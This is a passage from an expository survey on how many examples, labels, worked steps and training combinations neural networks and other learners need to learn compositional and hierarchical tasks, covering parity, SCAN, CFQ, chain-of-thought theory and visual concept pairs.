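*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) extends the idea to trees. In its hierarchical staircases, a new term can be the product of several earlier terms, so its length can double from one level to the next. For eight bits, the lowest level contains x1x2, x3x4, x5x6 and x7x8, the middle level contains x1x2x3x4 and x5x6x7x8, and the top level contains the product of all eight. The target is a weighted sum of these seven terms. Each layer of the network forms products of the terms found so far, fits the target with them, and discards those that don't contribute. The network doesn't have to search through all the long products, because it builds them only from the terms it has kept.

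Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network with about log2 d layers learns such tree-shaped targets from polynomially many examples. They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth units and moderate weights cannot even approximate these targets once d is large enough. These shallow networks behave like polynomials whose terms each involve few bits, but much of the target lies in terms with at least √d bits.

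The bound on the number of examples is loose. For the eight-bit target it is about 4 × 10^10 per layer, even with the constant and the logarithm set to one, although there are only 256 different inputs. The network also has an unusual design, with a built-in list of possible products and a selection step, and training adjusts its weights one at a time. Ren, Wang and Lee say the next goal is to train all the layers together in the ordinary way.

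A staircase target reveals more than parity does because its output adds the intermediate answers to the final one. In the three-bit case, the output is 3 only if all three bits are +1. Giving the learner the result of each step separately would reveal even more.

### Teaching one step at a time

In the earlier problem with ten relevant bits among 100, learning is easier if each example also shows the running answer after each relevant bit. The first running answer equals one of the 100 bits, and comparing each later answer with the one before it gives the value of another. The learner then only has to find the matching column of the data ten times, and 15 random examples are enough to do so with 95% confidence.

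| How the learner finds the ten bits | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every set | 49 | up to 1.7 × 10^13 sets to test |
| Solves equations | about 102 | about 10^6 elementary steps |
| Averages over examples, one weight at a time | about 10^13 | one pass over the examples |
| Reads the running answers | 15 | about 1,000 columns to compare |

For a learner with unlimited computing power, teaching the steps only reduces the examples needed from 49 to 15. The larger gain is in computation, because an easy search replaces an enormous one. Teaching the steps therefore saves a huge number of examples for learners that use extra examples in place of search, such as networks trained by gradient descent.

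Kim and Suzuki prove this for a small transformer. They arrange the relevant bits in a tree, like the hierarchical staircase, and train the network to write out the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, up to the final answer. When training supplies the correct earlier steps, one gradient update is enough. However, the network's output stage is built to compute the parity of any two values it attends to, so training only has to find which two.

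The idea of teaching in steps is much older than transformers. *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions* (Suppes and Takahashi, 1996) points out that learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n variables from examples takes 2^n trials, or 256 for eight variables. If the function is a binary tree over eight variables, it consists of seven functions of two variables, and a learner who gets feedback on each one needs four trials per function, or 28 in total. If the trials cover all the functions on a level at once, 12 are enough, four for each of the tree's three levels. When examples are drawn at random, the coupon collector's formula gives an expected total of about 58 trials for the seven functions taught separately, and about 1,570 for a learner who gets feedback only on the final answer.

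Suppes and Takahashi warn that their savings require a teacher who can choose the inputs to each function separately. This warning applies to most data on hierarchical tasks. If the examples are random inputs to the whole tree, some combinations at the upper levels may hardly ever occur. For example, if all seven functions are ANDs, the top function receives two 1s only when all eight variables are 1, which happens on average once in 256 examples, or once in 2^n for n variables. A learner that is allowed some error can ignore such a rare case, but one that must learn every rule perfectly cannot. Suppes and Takahashi suggest that this is why teachers break a complex subject into independent stages.

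Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan worked out a scheme for such lessons in 1994. *Hierarchical Concept Learning* (He, 2017) explains it with the concept of a good PhD applicant, who has high grades, high test scores and strong references, and is either an undergraduate or a master's student with a conference paper. The teacher splits this concept into five sub-concepts, each an AND or OR of two things the learner already has, such as "high grades and high test scores". The learner gets labelled examples of one sub-concept at a time and moves on once it has learned that one.

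In later lessons, the learner must work out the values of earlier sub-concepts itself, so small errors could accumulate. Rivest and Sloan's learner avoids this by keeping every candidate that fits its examples. It uses a new example only if all the surviving candidates for the earlier sub-concepts agree on it. On a test example, it answers "unsure" if the candidates disagree, so it never gives a wrong answer.

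With 100 attributes and 100 sub-concepts, there are at most about 158,000 candidates per lesson, few enough to list. The scheme needs about 6 × 10^11 examples in total to guarantee at most 10% "unsure" answers with 95% confidence. That is far more than anyone would want to label, though far fewer than the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. The rule against wrong answers accounts for much of that number. The scheme also needs a teacher who knows the whole decomposition and can present it in order.

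### Labels in an unknown order

Daniely proved in January 2026 that a network can learn a hierarchy of labels without being told which label belongs to which level. In Daniely's model, each training example carries many yes-or-no labels. Some are simple functions of the input, others are simple functions of those labels, and so on for any number of levels. A function counts as simple if the sign of a low-degree polynomial can compute it, which includes any function of a few yes-or-no values.

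The network is a residual network, and training adjusts one block of layers at a time to predict all the labels at once. The first block learns the labels that are simple functions of the input and fails on the rest. The next blocks sharpen the predictions for the learned labels until they are close to a definite yes or no. The labels one level up are then simple functions of the network's output, so the next block can learn them, and the network separates the levels just by learning the easiest labels first.

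If each label depends on a fixed number of others, the number of examples and the size of the network grow only polynomially with the number of labels and inputs, even when the hierarchy is very deep. For any circuit of modest size, Daniely constructs a set of labels, including the circuit's output, that makes the circuit learnable. Circuits of this size can compute ciphers and parity, so gradient descent can learn even the hardest cases in this section if the labels are detailed enough.

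A real teacher cannot label every step, because people don't know how their own brains recognise a car. Daniely's "brain dump" model allows for this. It represents the brain as a circuit with several levels of neurons, each computed from a few neurons below. Each extra label is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons on one level, some with their signs reversed, so the teacher never reveals a neuron directly. In a vote of five, the result matches a given voter about 69% of the time, so a learner with enough labels can recover a neuron from the many votes it took part in. Daniely proves that enough random votes almost always form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

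That number is large, and it grows with the number of neurons on a level, the square of the number of voters, and the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For 100 neurons per level, five voters, and inputs of 100 bits, it is roughly 170,000 labels per level on every example. The bounds for the network are larger still. With a million examples, the theorem requires more than 500 blocks for each level of the hierarchy. With 100 labels on three levels, each depending on two simpler ones, the bound on the number of examples exceeds 10^28. Daniely calls the bounds "likely far from optimal", and the theorem proves only that the growth is polynomial.

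A more serious limitation is that every example must come with all the labels that apply to it. In most data sets, a photograph of a dog is labeled "dog" but not also "animal", "fur" and "curved line". Daniely says it is easy to show that hierarchies remain learnable from one label per example, but that nobody has proved that gradient descent on a network can learn them this way. Daniely also suggests that language models succeed partly because the internet contains a vast number of labels, from simple to complex. This is plausible, but Daniely doesn't test whether such labels form a hierarchy.

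Labels also cost money, so it matters whether one counts examples or labels. In the running example, about 304 fully labelled strings are enough to determine every rule, while networks needed about 4,096 strings with class labels only. But each fully labelled string has seven labels, so the 304 strings take about 2,100 labels, and the saving falls from a factor of 13 to a factor of two. With five levels, each string has 31 labels, and the comparison is 304 examples, or about 9,400 labels, against 262,144 strings with class labels only. Teaching the intermediate symbols therefore saves labels mainly in deep hierarchies. These figures also favour teaching, since they compare a learner that makes ideal use of the labelled strings with an actual network.

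### How many worked solutions a learner needs

Language models often learn from worked solutions, or chains of thought. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. A fixed rule reads a string and adds one token, then does the same with the longer string, for T steps in total. The last token is the answer. The learner knows only that the rule belongs to a given class, and sees either the whole chain for each training example or just the answer.

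*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows how much seeing the intermediate steps can matter. In its example, a hidden rule uses a long sequence of bits, and given a string that matches the start of the sequence, it adds the next bit. The sequence starts with T zeros followed by T random bits, and each question is a row of between one and T zeros. After T steps, the answer to a question with t zeros is the t-th random bit. A learner that sees only the answers learns one random bit per question and nothing about the others. For T = 1,000, it needs about 1,600 random examples to reach 10% error.

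When the chain is visible, a question with t zeros also reveals the answers to all the shorter questions, because those bits appear in its chain. Nine random examples then cover 90% of the questions on average, whether T is a thousand or a million.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no tokens, the number of examples needed when the learner sees the steps does not depend on T, provided the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and Blumer and colleagues linked it to the number of examples needed for learning. When the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and proportional, depending on the class.

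Their bound includes a factor that can be exponentially large in the VC dimension. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed it in November with a simple method. The learner fits several rules, each to a different random resample of the training data, and chooses every token by majority vote. For yes-or-no tokens, the number of examples needed is then on the order of

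(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

the same as for learning to predict a single token. The number of rules in the vote grows only with the logarithm of T, and 16 are enough for 1,000 steps at 95% confidence. Voting matters because a single rule that fits all the training data may still go wrong at some step of a new chain, and longer chains give it more chances. The vote fails only at a step where at least half of the rules are wrong.

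These results help explain why Chang and colleagues found that extra steps stopped raising the data requirement once networks wrote them out. But a longer chain can still bring in new rules. In the running example, each level adds a table, which makes the class more flexible. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels, instead of multiplying by eight with each one.

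How much a worked step is worth depends on what it reveals. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure this by considering every rival rule whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each rival, they find the probability that both its steps and its answer match the truth on a random input. The chain-of-thought information is the negative logarithm of the highest such probability, and the number of examples needed is at most

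(ln |C| + ln(1/δ)) / information,

where |C| is the number of candidate rules, as in the theorem of Blumer and colleagues. Suppose every rival gives a wrong answer on at least 1% of inputs but shows wrong steps on at least half of them. The information is then at least ln 2, or 0.69, instead of 0.01, so each worked example is worth about 69 examples with answers only. In simulations with simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, showing the states each machine passed through reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

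The running example is much less favourable. A rival with perfect lower tables and seven wrong entries in the top one always writes the correct steps but gets 10.9% of the answers wrong. The steps don't help to detect it, and the information at ε = 0.1 is at most 0.116, against 0.105 for answers alone, so the guarantee barely improves. The measure also leaves out the difficulty networks have in detecting faint label correlations, a difficulty that visible steps could remove.

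Worked steps can also make learning worse when no candidate rule can reproduce the teacher's steps. A learner that tries to match them may then give bad answers, even when some candidate gets every answer right. This could happen when people write solutions that the learner cannot imitate or that contain mistakes. Altabaa and colleagues prove that seeing the steps never makes learning harder, in terms of information, if the true rule is among the candidates.

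All these theorems about chains count examples and assume that the learner can find a rule that fits them. The same assumption made parity look easy with 49 examples. Visible steps make it much more reasonable, because the learner can check each step separately. Joshi and colleagues construct a class of rules that can express any computation and that a learner can fit efficiently from full chains. The comparable guarantees for neural networks, from Kim and Suzuki and from Daniely, rely on specially designed architectures or training one layer at a time.

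## How many combinations must be seen before the rest are handled

Written steps let a learner check one rule at a time, so it may learn every rule without seeing every combination of them. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts correctly after seeing each part in training. Researchers test for it by holding back chosen combinations instead of random examples. Their results depend on both which combinations a network sees and how many.

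### Commands with a held-out verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known test, SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English built from 13 words. The learner translates each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump left twice" repeats that pair.

Five verbs (walk, look, run, jump and turn) can each be combined with "left" or "right", either directly or with "opposite" or "around" in between. That makes 30 movements, and every verb except "turn" can also stand alone, for a total of 34. Each movement can be done once, "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

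Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands. The best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. A network trained on 4% of the commands, or about 840, got 93% of the others right. Nearly every command contains two phrases, so each of the 102 phrases appears about 16 times in 840 commands, and the unseen commands are mostly new pairings of familiar phrases.

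The researchers then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set, except "jump" by itself. It still had 13,204 commands, or 63% of the total, which paired "twice", "around left" and all the other modifiers with the remaining verbs. The best network got 1.2% of the 7,706 missing commands right.

The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. The networks had again seen the phrase only by itself, but they had often produced the left-turn action, because "walk left" requires it. They had therefore seen how that action combines with others, which they had never seen for jumping. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, adding 16 raised it to 77.8%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

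Networks also failed when the test commands required longer outputs than any in training. After training on all 16,990 commands that required up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the longer ones right. Preventing it from stopping too early raised this to only 60.2%.

One can object that nothing in the training set for the "jump" test indicates that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", so a learner has to assume it. Lake and Baroni accepted that this might be too much to ask of a network, so they added the longer commands. *Jump to better conclusions*, a direct reply from 2018, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Later designs did better on SCAN. The one described in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better than other recurrent networks. According to *Compositionality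 decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no pattern, so they had probably not mastered any of the rules.

Training on the same kind of data can also give different results from one run to the next. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 recurrent networks on eight random lookup tables for three-bit strings and on all 64 ways of applying one table after another. They included each table in full but held back two of the eight possible inputs for each combination. Only about 2% of the networks got more than 80% of the withheld cases right. Small accidents such as the order of the examples, rather than the starting weights, determined which networks succeeded. A network trained directly on what its hidden layer should represent, which is a form of intermediate label, solved 96% of all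 the combined cases without seeing any of them in training.

### Familiar rules in unfamiliar combinations

SCAN's splits each test one kind of novelty. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (*Measuring Compositional Generalization*, 2019) wanted a general measure of how new the combinations in a test are. Their data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions about films, companies and the people connected with them. The learner must turn each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded the rules used for each.

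Keysers and colleagues call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" All the atoms are familiar, but the compound is new. If a compound has share p of the training set and share q of the test set (after some weighting), the compound divergence is

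1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9,

where the sum runs over all compounds. It is 0 when the two sets have the same mix of compounds and 1 when they have none in common. The small power on p means that the presence of a compound in training counts for much more than its frequency. Suppose a test set consists of two compounds in equal shares. If one of them makes up 1% of the training set and the other 99%, the divergence is 0.13. If the rare one is missing altogether, it jumps to 0.46.

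The researchers searched for splits with the highest compound divergence they could reach, about 0.7, while keeping the atoms almost equally common in the training and test sets. All three networks they tested, two of them transformers, scored above 95% on random splits, even with a tenth of the usual 96,000 training questions. On the high-divergence splits, with all 96,000, their average scores were between 14.9% and 18.9%. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

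Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence explained more than 80% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in sentence length explained at most 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same decline even for architectures designed to generalise compositionally.

### Language models and later tests

Large language models have since done far better on both tests. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a code-writing model from OpenAI to solve at least 99% of every version of SCAN, including the one with longer outputs, using 14 examples in its prompt. The model broke each command into shorter ones, then translated these in order. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues used a similar method to set a new record on CFQ with 1% of the usual training data. Both results relied on written steps, and the models had also read a huge amount of English, in which "jump"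 and "walk" appear in similar places. They therefore already had evidence, missing from SCAN, that the two words are used alike.

In 2023 the creators of SCAN showed that a network can learn the missing assumption from practice. They trained an ordinary transformer on many small puzzles, each with its own invented words and meanings, in which it had to work out new combinations from a few examples. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn, which they had suggested as a remedy in 2017. The trained network generalised to new words much as people did on similar puzzles, and it handled SCAN's held-out verb, but it still failed on outputs longer than those it had practised.

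Success on SCAN does not guarantee success in a less familiar setting. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a network changes coloured shapes on a grid, for example by rotating a shape and then moving it up. They trained networks of about a million parameters on single changes and some two-step sequences, then tested them on other two-step sequences made of the same changes. The best network got 81% of new grids right for sequences it had trained on and 0.1% for the others. More training examples and longer training did not help. The networks often made a change they had practised instead of the one the task specified.

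The best network in that comparison was a looped one, like those that Kohli and colleagues found could combine withheld facts, but it did almost as poorly as the others on unfamiliar sequences. In February 2026, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave a version of the tasks to the leading language models, with worked examples in the prompt, and reported similar kinds of failure. Stronger models have appeared since.

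### Eighty-five tasks out of 100,000

These experiments show how networks fail, but not how many combinations should be enough. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. Each task consists of T steps, with D possible operations at each step, so there are D^T tasks. With D = 10 and T = 5, that is 100,000. The learner sees demonstrations of some of the tasks, then gets a few demonstrations of a new task and has to carry it out.

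The theorem states that about

D × ln(100 × D × T)

randomly chosen training tasks are enough. For the example this is 10 × ln 5,000, or about 85 tasks. If each task has plenty of demonstrations, the learner identifies every operation in a new task with probability at least 98%.

The proof is a version of the coupon collector's argument. A random task includes a particular operation at a particular step with probability 1/D, so the chance that n random tasks all miss it is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are D × T pairs of an operation and a step, so the chance that any pair is missing is below D × T × e^(−n/D). With 85 tasks this is 50 × e^(−8.5), or about 1%. The other 1% covers mistakes in working out the new task from its demonstrations. On average, a little over 40 random tasks are enough to show every operation at every step, and the rest reduce the chance that a pair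 is missing.

The theorem depends on three conditions. The learner must see the result of every step, so that it can study each step separately. Any two operations at a step must give different results often enough for the learner to tell them apart. Finally, each training task must have an unlimited number of demonstrations.

Abedsoltan and colleagues remove the last condition, which adds a small risk of error. Suppose the learner considers 1,000 possible operations for each step, any two of which disagree on at least half of all inputs. Then 141 demonstrations of each training task, about 12,000 in total, keep the added risk below 1%. Learning a new task takes about 86 more. Under the theorem, the learner therefore needs few training tasks but many demonstrations of each.

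The number of tasks needed also depends heavily on how they are chosen. The proof only requires that every operation appears at every step, so ten tasks could be enough if no two use the same operation at the same step. A poor selection could include 90,000 tasks and still never show a particular operation at a particular step.

| Training tasks (D = 10, T = 5) | Number | Tasks the learner has no basis for handling |
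|---|---|---|
| Chosen to show every operation at every step | 10 | none |
| Drawn at random | about 85 | none, with 99% probability |
| Every task that avoids one operation at one step | 90,000 | 10,000 |

### Parity again, with tasks in place of examples

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the theorem on parity, where each choice of relevant bits is a separate task. They trained a small transformer on sequences of about 40 solved examples, with each sequence drawn from a single task. They then gave it solved examples from a parity it had not trained on and had it answer a new example of that parity, without changing its weights.

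When the examples showed only the final answers, the network did barely better than guessing on unseen parities of two bits out of ten, no matter how many of the 45 possible parities it had trained on. It also did poorly on new strings for parities it had trained on, so its difficulty was not only in combining familiar parts. Without written steps, a parity is a single step with as many possible operations as there are parities, so the theorem offers no saving.

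When the examples also showed the running answer after each relevant bit, the network trained on 122 random tasks with 15 bits was more than 95% accurate on unseen tasks, whether three or seven of the bits mattered. There are 455 parities of three bits and 6,435 of seven, so the network needed no more training tasks even when there were 14 times as many possible tasks. The researchers could also read the relevant bit for each step from the network's internal states with more than 91% accuracy, which is good evidence that the network identified the operation at each step, as the learner in the theorem does.

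The same pattern held for chains of additions and multiplications, where training on a few hundred tasks was enough to handle more than 33 million. When the task was to translate a word through a series of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues think this happened because small errors accumulated along the chain, an effect the theorem does not include.

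They then deliberately chose poor sets of training tasks. Each task was the parity of three bits out of ten, always in ascending order, which gives 120 possible tasks. When they left out the eight tasks that contained both bit 4 and bit 6, the network still scored 96.2% on them. When they left out the 20 tasks with bit 5 in the middle position, it scored 45.6% on those, no better than guessing.

Both training sets contained more than 80% of all the tasks. The difference is that the network had used bits 4 and 6 at the right steps in other tasks, but had never used bit 5 at the second step. It had used bit 5 at the first or last step in 16 tasks, but could not transfer this to the second step. A person would probably have treated "use bit 5" as the same operation at every step, but the theorem does not assume that a learner can do this.

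### Colours and shapes

Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh study the same question for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using pairs of concepts such as colour and shape. Each concept has n values, so there are n² combinations, but the training images include only k combinations for each value. The network learns to name both values and is then tested on images of the combinations left out of training.

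When two concepts had three values each and every value appeared in two combinations, a standard image network was trained on six of the nine possible combinations. It was nearly perfect on those, but its accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on the other three. The drop was much smaller for some concepts than for others. These figures are favourable because the researchers selected the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations.

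Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80%, but the researchers made this comparison with only one combination per value. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the images can't show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape, and adding more images of red squares doesn't change that.

Adding new combinations did help. With fewer than 10% of the combinations, networks did not even form features that could distinguish the values. With 25 to 75%, a simple classifier could identify both concepts from the network's internal states, and accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60 to 80%. Accuracy passed 90% on most of the data sets only when networks saw more than 75% of the combinations. At that point, the network's internal state for an image was close to a sum of two parts, one for its colour and one for its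 shape.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's states are exactly such sums, and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that handles all the others. This works because of the same arithmetic as in Brady and colleagues' example of a penguin in a desert. Adding the states for a red square and a blue circle, then subtracting the state for a red circle, gives the state for a blue square.

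With ten colours and ten shapes, the rule requires seeing 20 of the 100 combinations. The networks that learned from scratch needed more than 75% of them, largely because they first had to form states with this structure.

Even with perfect sums, the seen combinations must all be connected through shared colours and shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and the training images show red and blue only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. Every colour and shape appears in two combinations, but the seen sums don't determine the sum for a red triangle. Adding some amount to the parts for red and blue, and subtracting it from the parts for square and circle, leaves every seen sum unchanged but changes the sum for a red triangle. One image of a red triangle would fix its sum and the sums for the seven other missing combinations.

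Large pretrained networks have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues took the states of networks such as CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and fitted the parts for each value from two combinations. The best network exceeded 90% on at least one concept in every data set, but none was reliable on all of them. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best on shapes. All the networks improved with more varied combinations. Even a pretraining collection of 400 million captioned images has few or no examples of some pairs, such as "melted apple".

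### Facts that leave a composition open

The missing red triangle is an example of a general problem that Rydel (2026) analyses for simple networks in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*. In Rydel's artificial worlds, every entity has a position in space and every relation is a fixed step. The learner sees facts such as "relation x leads from a to b" and adjusts the positions and steps until they fit the facts. The learner isn't told the law that these worlds obey, which is that taking step x and then step y is the same as taking step z.

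Suppose that x leads from a to b, y leads from b to c, and z leads from a to c. Using the same letters for positions and steps, a learner that fits these facts has

a + x − b = 0, b + y − c = 0 and a + z − c = 0.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives x + y − z = 0, which is the law, and it then holds for every other pair of entities. But if the only fact about z connects two entities that appear nowhere else, e and f, the third equation becomes e + z − f = 0. The other equations can't eliminate e and f, so z could be any step. The learner can fit every fact and still be wrong about where z leads from a.

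Rydel proves that the training facts determine a law if and only if the law's equation is a weighted sum of the equations for the facts. The theory is "spectral" because it divides the training data into independent components and calculates how fast a network learns each one. The components that the data don't constrain at all correspond to the freedom in z.

Networks with one, two or three layers were first trained on facts that did not determine the law. After a single fact that determined it was added, and after 2,000 more passes through the data, their accuracy on withheld combinations rose to 77%, 100% and 100%, respectively. Identical networks that continued training without the fact scored 11%, 3% and 3%. In another experiment, networks learned two separate groups of entities and then a single fact that connected them. Before learning that fact, they answered at most one of 80 questions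 across the two groups correctly. Afterward they answered nearly all of them, although most networks temporarily forgot some of the older facts.

A network that hasn't finished learning can also do badly on a composition that its data determine. When Rydel's data determined 16 laws, the one-layer networks took between 4,000 and 21,000 passes to learn each one, depending on how strongly the facts supported it. A low score on unseen combinations can mean either that the evidence is missing or that training stopped too soon, and more training helps only in the second case. In the worlds Rydel studied, one can calculate before training whether the evidence is missing.

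These networks are linear, meaning that they only multiply by weights and add, and the relations in the worlds also add up. We don't know whether the predictions about timing apply to ordinary networks. The point about missing evidence is more general because it concerns which answers fit the data, not how the learner searches for them. SCAN's held-out verb is a similar case, since a learner could fit every training command and still treat "jump" as unlike any other word.

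### Examples that really need two steps

An example can also fail to show which composition produced it, when a simpler explanation fits. Ma and Anand (2026) studied this in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, using programs that transform coloured grids. The programs are built from a set of 119 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour. A language model sees three pairs of input and output grids and has to write the program that turns each input into its output.

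Mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom has the same effect as a single operation, turning it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand call such a two-step program reducible. Even when a program is irreducible, the examples may not show it. If all three input grids are symmetrical, mirroring them and then changing a colour gives the same result as only changing the colour.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model that could not write these programs beforehand, on 450 one-step examples and 100 two-step ones. They then gave it 500 new two-step tasks, with 64 attempts at each. The table gives the share of tasks it solved at least once.

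| Two-step training programs | Example grids chosen to rule out one-step programs | Ordinary example grids |
|---|---|---|
| No shorter program does the same | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| A shorter program does the same | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% averages six training runs and excludes a seventh that failed to train properly. Including that run lowers it to 16.4%. Either way, 100 examples taught the model something about combining operations only if they required two steps, and they worked much better if the grids made this visible. The share of tasks solved fell to about 11% when Ma and Anand replaced a quarter of the good examples with reducible ones, and to about 1% when they replaced them all.

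With 250 irreducible examples, the model solved 33.6% of the tasks. It succeeded with 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, and did much better with some operations than others. For example, it solved more than two thirds of the tasks whose last operation was enlarging a grid horizontally, and none of those that ended with a crop. Larger models did somewhat better, and one with 32 billion parameters solved 36.6%.

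The skill hardly extended to longer programs. After training on 250 two-step examples, the model solved 2.2% of three-step tasks. Models trained on longer programs did better on shorter ones: after training on 250 three-step examples, the model solved 6.0% of two-step tasks, probably because a three-step program contains two-step programs. Adding 250 three-step examples to the original mixture raised accuracy on four-step tasks only from 0.9% to 2.3%, and another 250 brought no further gain. Yao and colleagues similarly found that each extra hop required many more questions. In the D^T theorem, by contrast, the number of steps hardly matters, but the theorem assumes visible steps. The model here wrote whole programs directly, without working through the intermediate grids.

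Ma and Anand also tried reinforcement learning, which lets a model make many attempts and rewards the successful ones. A model that had trained only on one-step programs still produced almost no two-step solutions after reinforcement learning. There were no successes to reward, because 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks had given no correct program. For a model that had seen 100 two-step examples, reinforcement learning increased the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points. The gain disappeared at 512 attempts, so reinforcement learning had made some solutions more likely without adding new ones.

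Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning does teach models to combine skills. Ma and Anand suggest that those models had already been trained on the combinations in pretraining, while their own had not. They tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters and two standard reinforcement learning methods, so larger models or methods that reward intermediate steps might give different results.

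The effect was smaller in ordinary language. Ma and Anand fine-tuned models on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a collection meant to require facts from two passages, and scored them from 0 to 1 by how closely their answers matched the right ones. On test questions that did require both passages, models trained on similar questions scored 0.791. Models trained on questions that a single passage could answer scored 0.752, and those trained on ordinary one-passage questions scored 0.733. The questions were sorted only approximately, and the model already knew many of the facts, which may explain the narrow gap.
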